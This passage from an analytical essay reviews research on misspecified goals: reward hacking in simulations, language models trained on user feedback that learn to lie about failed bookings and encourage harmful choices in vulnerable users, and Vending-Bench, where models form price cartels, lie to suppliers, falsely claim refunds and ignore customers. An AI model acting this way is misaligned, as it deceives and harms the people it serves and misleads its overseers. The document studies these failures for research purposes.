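In the other experiment from 2022, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt mainly varied capability. They wrote nine faulty goals for four simulations, which covered road traffic, an epidemic, insulin for a diabetic patient and the video game Riverraid. For each goal, they trained neural networks of very different sizes and judged the results by a formula for what they really wanted.

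In one of the traffic simulations, cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway. A network controls some of the merging cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the others. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys, but they gave the network the similar-sounding goal of a high average speed. Small networks merged and slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

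An invented example shows why this scores well. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the slip road. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it waits, the other nine travel at 25 and it stands still, so the average speed rises to 22.5. On a 6-kilometre journey, merging gives every car a trip of 5 minutes. If the tenth car waits half an hour, the others take only 4 minutes but it takes 34, and the average trip time rises to 7 minutes.

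Five of the nine faulty goals led to a worse true outcome as the networks grew. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, so a developer who tested only small networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting bad networks by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each method did poorly on at least one task.

Pan and colleagues use "optimisation power" to include not only model size but also finer control, better information and longer training. In Riverraid, an agent whose training goal put too little weight on smooth flying at first improved on both that goal and the true goal, but got worse on the true goal as training continued.

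Greater capability sometimes improved the true score as well as the proxy. Pan and colleagues rewarded some Riverraid agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, then judged them by the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better and survived much longer, so they collected more points by passing checkpoints. A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, but overall the two scores rose together.

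Some of the failures also depend on what Pan and colleagues counted as the true outcome. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored worse on the true outcome because it also included the political cost of restricting people before the danger was visible. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true outcome was the cost of treatment for a poorer patient. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Someone who valued health above all would judge that the larger networks did better.

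### Doing worse than ordinary practice

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also simulated insulin treatment, but they treated health as the true goal and savings on insulin as the proxy. They compared the trained machine with a base policy, an ordinary way of acting such as a model of how people drive. They define reward hacking as optimising a reasonable proxy and achieving a worse true outcome than the base policy. This is closer to a comparison with a human baseline than Gao and colleagues' experiment, although the drivers are simulated.

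A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that the base policy produces. Average speed passes this test, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds do go with shorter journeys. The link breaks once a machine does something human drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping indefinitely on a slip road. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

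true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the correlation, and χ² measures how differently the machine and the base policy spread their time over situations and actions. Suppose r is 0.8 and the machine gains 1 standard deviation on the proxy. If χ² is 1, the true gain must be at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the machine may do worse than the base policy.

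The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score when the machine strays from the base policy. Developers using RLHF already subtract a similar penalty, but theirs compares individual actions. In the insulin simulation, a machine could give slightly too little insulin each time. Each dose would look close to normal treatment, but the patient's glucose would end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise unusual situations as well as unusual actions. The table gives the true outcome in four of their tests, using the version of the penalty that worked best in each. Higher numbers are better.

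| Test | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Training on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In every test, training on the proxy alone produced far worse results than ordinary practice, while adding the penalty produced better results than ordinary practice, even though the goal was still wrong. Training with the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true goal in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only about 21% in the epidemic simulation.

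These figures somewhat overstate the benefit a developer could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true outcome. A developer who could measure that outcome would have less need for a proxy. In the language model test, the new penalty was only slightly better than the usual one, which reached 16.81. The "true" score in that test came from a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on because they found that a model could hack it too.

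Another approach is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. This only rules out doing worse than the base policy, which is a weak guarantee if that policy is poor.

The basic problem also occurs when the agent is a language model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid worlds from 2017. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but a hidden measure of safe performance did not improve and sometimes got worse.

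### Winning customers, votes and attention

Companies want sales, and politicians want votes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to win both and to attract attention on social media. The models wrote pitches for real products, statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories, and were told to stay truthful. Both had about 8 billion parameters, so the experiment varied the goal and the training but not capability.

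In each contest, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, simulated an audience of 20 people from short biographies, and the audience compared two messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In a version of the method called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o, a larger model, judged whether the messages were deceptive or harmful. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained one.

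| Goal and model | Gain (points above 50%) | Type of falsehood | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misleading claims about the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misleading claims about the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Votes, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Attention, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
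| Attention, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models got better at their goals, and in five of the six cases they also produced more falsehoods. In one pitch, Qwen or Llama advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. But only a small share of the output contained falsehoods, and the relative increases make that share sound larger. The 40% rise in Qwen's misleading pitches was from about 9 to 13 pitches out of 1,024. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts attracted more attention and contained less disinformation, so models could improve at their goals without producing more falsehoods.

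El and Zou's abstract also pairs some figures that come from different results. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. One method gave Llama a gain of 6.3 points and a 5.7% rise in deception, while the other gave it a gain of 5.9 points and a 14% rise. The election figures combine results from two different models. The social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and a 189% rise in disinformation, do belong together.

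El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age, education and income instead of biographies. The models again learned to win. Misleading sales claims rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%, but average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The harm therefore seems to depend on which audience the model is trained to please.

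Human judges in one test preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the result with the simulated audience, so the gain in sales appeal was probably real. People also checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. But the experiment didn't compare the models with human copywriters. It also didn't include models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the extra falsehoods may come from the additional training rather than the attempt to win.

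### Finding the users who reward bad advice

A company could also train its model on its users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated users who give answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. They started with a version of Llama that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

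In one test, a user asked a model for help booking a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another test, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model learned to encourage them.

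Real users are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also varied the share who did. Even when only 2% of the therapy users were open to this kind of manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful advice almost only to them. Average approval would rise in this case, so a company that looked only at averages would probably see nothing wrong.

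The remedies were often disappointing. Williams and colleagues added safety examples until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The model then did better on standard safety tests but gave almost as much harmful advice as before. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tests, but in the booking test the model switched from lying to a tactic that was harder to notice, asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

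When the model encouraged a harmful choice, its private reasoning almost always presented this as good for the user. That is also worrying for anyone who hopes that a machine will be kind if it cares about well-being. Williams and colleagues warn, however, that such reasoning may not show how the model really reached its answer.

Williams and colleagues used AI models to play the users and to supply most of the verdicts on harm, and they wrote the situations so that harmful answers would earn approval. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find users who approve of harmful answers, if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o offers some evidence from actual use. Williams and colleagues saw similar harm in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited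 to one small model.

### Whether more capable models do better

*SpecBench* (2026) compares programming models of different ability. Each model can see one set of tests for the software it writes, and a hidden set then checks whether the software meets the specification. Strong and weak models all passed nearly all the visible tests. The weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests, and the gap was smaller for the stronger ones. In this case, the more capable models did better by the intended measure as well as by the proxy.

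No model closed the gap completely, though, and the models compared may also differ in their training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) better separates the effects of ability and training. It compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, and the one with extra reinforcement learning hacked its reward substantially more often. Both results could easily be true of the same model if greater ability helps it understand what people want while harder training on a score teaches it to take shortcuts.

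The wider evidence is just as mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects earlier findings on how problems change as models grow. For reward hacking, it lists both the drops that Pan and colleagues found and a 6.9-billion-parameter model that over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Most of the comparisons it collects cover only two to five model sizes.

Canale also ran a small experiment on how much extra training it takes to correct a fault in models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computing power needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. For risky attitudes that the models expressed, it grew roughly as size to the power of 0.48, so a model 100 times larger needed about 9 times as much. The growth was steeper among the largest models, which suggests that tests on small models may underestimate the effort needed for larger ones. The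 result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, was inconclusive.

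## Simulated businesses: models told to make a profit

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has AI models run businesses, has told dozens of language models to make a profit and published what they earned and how they went about it. Shop owners give their managers the same goal, and hardly anyone objects to it. Few owners add that the manager mustn't lie to suppliers or keep money owed to customers, because they expect a decent person to know that already.

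The first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), mainly tested whether a model could keep a small business going. The better models usually made a profit from a vending machine, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. Newer models do well enough in a harder version that it matters how they make their profit.

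### One machine for one year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute worse goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

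The prompt tells the model to maximise its profits and bank balance, and warns that it will be "judged solely" on that balance at the end of the year. People discussing the results online also quote an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance.

The specified objective is therefore the final balance, which leaves out the interests of customers and suppliers and some things the owner would care about. The business has no second year, so any goodwill left at the end has no value. The score also excludes the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts at $810 a year for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $104 for its GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting this cost would cut Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

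In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. In the July 2026 round, the models knew their rivals were also AI models but saw only human names. They could report one another to the management, which sent the same automatic reply every time and never stepped in.

### What the models earned and how they behaved

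The table shows each model's average balance over five or six solo runs, alongside its conduct as described by Andon Labs and in press accounts of the company's tests. The conduct comes from both the solo version and the version with rivals, because a model can only fix prices when it has rivals.

| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price cartel, false claims to suppliers, a refund it claimed to have paid |
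| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Price cartels, invented quotes, no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Fewer price cartels, no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Started price cartels, made a false claim to a supplier |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Accurate quotes, full refunds, cartels in one Arena round but not in another |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Price cartels, invented quotes, almost no refunds, 11 broken agreements |
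| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, proposed a cartel, 2 broken agreements |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No cartels, but lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This keeps honest mistakes out of the count, though it may also miss some lies.

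Opus 4.6 set a record when it came out in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and by deceiving suppliers about its past purchases. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that, in the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

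Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception in Opus 4.8, which also earned much less. This broke the pattern of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which alone might have suggested that better business skills bring worse conduct. Opus 4.8 earned less mostly for reasons that had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine nearly empty.

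Honesty may explain some of the difference. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half those that Opus 4.8 accepted, partly by inventing rival quotes. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning it did, so a model can evidently lose a lot of money for reasons unrelated to honesty. Long reasoning probably fills the model's working memory, and the model forgets things when it has to replace the contents with a summary.

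Fable 5 behaved less ethically than Opus 4.8 but gained little by it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to start price-fixing in an Arena round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it finished behind both. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the rival's prices. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that it avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

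GPT-5.5 behaved much better than Opus 4.7. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 earned about 31% less than Opus 4.7 when running alone, but more in the Arena, where it had rivals. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, attributed the Arena win simply to lower prices in an interview for Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Nobody has separated the effect of GPT-5.5's honesty on its earnings from the effects of other differences between the two models.

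Among the newest models, the top earner never lied but the runner-up did, although both come from OpenAI. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but still lied to suppliers. Capability alone doesn't predict conduct in this simulation. Training probably matters a good deal, but outsiders can't see enough of it to say which part matters.

### What the misconduct was worth

The July Arena round gives a rough price for one kind of misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover all six games, refunds cost Sol about $109 a game. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol's refunds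 therefore came to about 1.5% of its balance. (TechRepublic presents $11,182 as Opus 5's score in this contest, but that is its solo score.)

Opus 5 saved very little by refusing refunds, and customers got almost none of what it owed them. In one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and carried no clear penalty. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it gave up something of value that its score didn't count in exchange for a tiny gain in that score.

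Lying to suppliers could be more profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The new supplier matched that price, which cut the cost of each soda by 26%. Andon Labs regards asking for a low price as normal negotiation, but Opus 5.5 made a false statement of fact about what it was paying. Many human buyers bluff as well.

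Cartels were a less reliable source of profit, because the members cheated each other. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. As soon as they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the management and demanded a fine or disqualification.

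An example with invented sales figures shows why Sol's move was tempting. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and makes a $6.50 profit. If one charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20. Sol's advantage lasted a day. In the example, once all three charge $2.14, each makes $6.40, slightly less than under the agreement.

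GPT-5.6 Sol's record also qualifies the praise that OpenAI's models received. Andon Labs described the earlier GPT models as its example of scoring well without misconduct, and called GPT-6 Sol the first GPT model to lie to suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been honest with suppliers and generous to customers, but it broke an agreement that it had proposed to its rivals. The agreement was a greater wrong than breaking it, since cartels keep prices high and breaking this one helped customers.

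### How far below people the models are

The models earn much less than a skilled person could, if Andon Labs's estimate is right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites the estimate in its description *Vending-Bench 2*: a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that.

The $63,000 figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not the result of anyone running the machine. An ordinary person would have to read thousands of messages and notice every fraudulent supplier, and might make far less. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the best scores, which shows them rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though a straight line is a weak guide that far ahead.

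If the estimate is roughly right, models began to cheat well before they could outdo people at making money. A model whose goal gives it no reason to pay refunds can ignore requests for them without having the superhuman capability that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky. There is also no human baseline for conduct, so nobody knows how many people would pay refunds to imaginary customers if their own reward depended on the final balance.

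### How much the results can support

Five or six runs are enough to rank some of these models by earnings but not others. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181 for their scores, so either could be the better earner. The gap of about $3,400 between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is larger than those two models' combined margins of error and is probably real.

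Comparisons of the models' conduct are less reliable. In separate business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but its rate of collusion was still higher after allowing for this. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledge that their observations are too limited to compare the models' trustworthiness with confidence.

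The models also often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 turned down one price agreement because it was risky and "probably against the rules". A model that knows it is being tested can therefore behave worse, because nobody real gets hurt, or better, because someone may be watching. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 usually declined because of the possible consequences, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often appealed to ethics. Restraint that depends on consequences may not last if management never acts on complaints.

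Petersson doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that today's models can. He is right that the difference matters, but the simulation can't show how a model would treat customers it believed were real. In its summary of a talk by Petersson, AI Engineer (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason Andon Labs moved into real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

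Results from outside the simulation have so far been more informative about models' competence than their honesty, because a model that can't yet make a profit, honestly or dishonestly, reveals little about what it would do to increase one. In December 2025, according to Futurism, a Claude agent with $1,000 ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and ruined itself financially by buying things like a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and try to make real profits. A business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and another called Same Day Funeral Programs had made two and lost $503.

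### Adding honesty to the instructions

The most serious objection is that a model told to do whatever it takes, and judged only on money, could reasonably conclude that its owner wants ruthless play, just as poker players expect to bluff. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had the same goal, and one refunded every customer while the other refunded none, so the prompt doesn't force a model to cheat. It may still lead some models to cheat, and they might treat customers properly if an owner simply asked them to run a profitable shop. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had announced Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before these results appeared. Either the pressure to make money brought out behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, or the earlier models were even more deceptive.

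A follow-up experiment could run the same models with one more sentence in the prompt, telling them to be honest and obey the law. If the misconduct disappeared and earnings hardly changed, the original goal would merely have left something out, and the problem would be easy to fix. If earnings fell, the drop would measure the cost of honesty. If the models obeyed the sentence but found other ways to take advantage of people, designers would need to describe what they wanted much more fully.

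The exact wording could matter a lot. An instruction never to lie to customers wouldn't have helped the people Opus 5 owed money, because it ignored their emails rather than lying to them directly. Honesty wouldn't rule out an open cartel either. An instruction to obey the law would rule one out, but only if the model applied it consistently. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, and later proposed similar agreements anyway. A good experiment would therefore compare a general appeal to honesty with specific rules, such as an order to pay every valid refund, and include a version without "whatever it takes".

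Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. The nearest evidence that TechRepublic mentions comes from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI models manage other AI models. Explicitly telling the managers not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. But that instruction named the behaviour it was meant to prevent, so the result doesn't show whether a general request for honesty would restrain a model that could make more money by being dishonest.

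## Comparisons of machines and people pursuing the same public goal

Nobody has run Andon Labs' vending machine by hand for a simulated year, so there is no human result to compare with its models' results. In other fields, researchers have compared machines with judges who decide whom to jail before trial, doctors who choose patients for extra care, referees who divide money between players, and canvassers who ask for donations. Each machine has roughly the same goal as the people it is compared with, and researchers can score both on a single measure.

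Most of these studies predate 2025 and used much simpler programs than today's language models, so they are better evidence about the choice of goal than about what machines can now do.

### Whom to jail before trial

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In 2018, a group of economists and computer scientists published a study of whether a program could make this decision better than judges. They trained it to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider at the time. They simulated a rule that jails the defendants with the highest predicted risk.

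If the rule had jailed as many people as the judges did, it would have cut crime by between 14.4% and 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed between 18.5% and 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

The ranges are wide because the rule would release some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody can observe what those people would have done outside jail. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that the data don't record, such as how the defendant behaved in court. The low figures assume the worst case, that everyone the judges jailed would have offended if released. The high figures assume, roughly, that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

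The researchers also made a comparison that doesn't require guessing whether jailed defendants would have missed court. New York courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. The program then picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record. If 9 of those 20 missed court, jailing them would have left 70 people free and cut the number who missed court from 15 to 6, a reduction of 9 compared with the strict judge's 5.

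These numbers are invented, but the real result was similar. If stricter judges had chosen their extra detainees by predicted risk, they could have reduced crime by 75.8% more than they did, or achieved the actual reduction by jailing only 48.2% as many extra people.

Holding the jailing rate constant protects defendants' liberty, because a program designed only to prevent missed court dates would otherwise jail everyone. A legal floor protected the omitted good in the same way in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The constant rate also separates predictive skill from preferences about how many people to jail, so a judge who wants to jail fewer people doesn't look worse at predicting.

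The measure still leaves out some things that judges care about. A judge might release a fairly risky defendant because he looks after small children, and many people would approve, but this comparison counts the decision as a mistake. Later work suggests that such mercy doesn't explain all of judges' apparent mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a study by the economist Rambachan of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He found that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, which roughly means that no consistent way of weighing the outcomes, combined with accurate predictions, would have led to those decisions.

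Laypeople sometimes predict reoffending about as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment that had found this and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. Their lead was especially large when participants didn't learn straight away whether each guess was right, which is probably closer to a judge's working conditions.

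The results of simulating a rule also depend on the assumption that judges would follow it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, and some also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. An accurate program could therefore make the system less fair if judges act on its advice selectively.

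The research led to a practical tool, and Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge support from the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency for building an algorithm for New York City. But the state's politicians had meanwhile changed the goal. Yale Scientific reports that under a reform that took effect in January 2020, people arrested for nonviolent crimes went free without bail whatever their predicted risk. By one estimate, this could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 43%, about as much as the program's best case, although the reform did not aim to hold crime constant. Dressel, who had co-written the experiment that Lin and colleagues repeated, welcomed the reform because she thought that risk should not decide who loses their liberty before a trial, an objection that better predictions would not address.

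### One health program, two possible goals

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a program that helps American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and specially trained nurses. By industry estimates at the time, such programs scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45% for the extra care.

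The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among people with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that scores patients by predicted cost will therefore rate Black patients as healthier than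 equally sick White patients, even if its cost predictions are accurate.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new programs on the same kind of data by the same method, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each program ranked highest.

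| The program predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The program trained to predict total cost predicts cost best, and the one trained to predict chronic conditions predicts those best, so the hospital can't choose between them by accuracy. Whoever chooses what a program predicts is deciding whose needs count, even if the choice looks like a technical detail. In this case, the choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

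The 26.7% in the last row is well below the simulated 46.5%, partly because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a program can only predict.

There was some reason to choose cost, since these care schemes aim partly to save money. But they save it mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on other things, such as home help. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget might therefore do better with the program in the second row. Cost was a biased measure of illness before anyone made it a target, so Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain the failure.

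The people who joined the scheme also serve as a rough human baseline. They were only 1.3% of the sample, and joined mostly because doctors chose them after seeing the program's scores. Obermeyer and colleagues compared them with groups of the same size that a program alone would have chosen.

| Who chooses the patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those chosen |
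|---|---|---|
| Doctors, with the scores in front of them | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| A program that predicts cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| A program that predicts chronic conditions | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Replacing the doctors with the cost program raised the share of illness reached by 1.4 percentage points, even though the program had the wrong goal, but it chose slightly fewer Black patients than the doctors did. Changing the program's goal raised the share by another 2.9 points, about twice the gain from replacing the doctors.

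The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Eligibility rules limited whom they could enrol, and they may have preferred patients whom the scheme could help. A count of conditions ignores this and treats a mild case like a severe one. Somebody with six serious illnesses might also gain less from extra appointments than somebody with two, although the hospital assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most.

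The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the program's target from cost to an index combining health and cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix was fairly easy because the fault was visible in records that the hospital already kept. A benefit that nobody records would be much harder to add to the goal.

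### Dividing money by majority vote

People disagree much more about how to share money than about whether sick people should get care. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) therefore let voters define the goal in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They trained a program at the AI company DeepMind to find a sharing rule that a majority of players would prefer.

In each round of Koster and colleagues' game, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. All four then chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee divided it among them. The researchers compared the program's rule for dividing the fund with three standard ones. The table shows an invented round in which the rich player puts in 4 of 10 coins and each poor player puts in both of theirs, so the fund grows from 10 to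 16 coins.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Shares in proportion to coins put in | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 1.9 | 4.7 |

All three rules can claim to be fair, but each has a weakness. With equal shares, players can keep their own coins and still receive part of what others contribute, and contributions fell over time. Proportional shares preserve the initial inequality. The third rule rewards effort, but rich players contributed little when the others were much poorer.

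Training the program on live players would have taken far too long, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained the program on these simulated players. The program learned a version of the third rule that returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. New groups then played for real money under two rules and voted on which to use in the final rounds. The program's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against proportional shares and 54.5% against the third rule. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4% against the third rule, which was not reliably different from a tie.

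Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games where the poorer players had 4 coins each, 63.3% of 244 new players preferred the program to the human referees. The referees were less willing than the program to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave poor players too little for contributing most of what they had. Their training was short compared with the program's, although they also had a lifetime's experience of fairness. The experiment did not include economists or experienced mediators, who might have done better.

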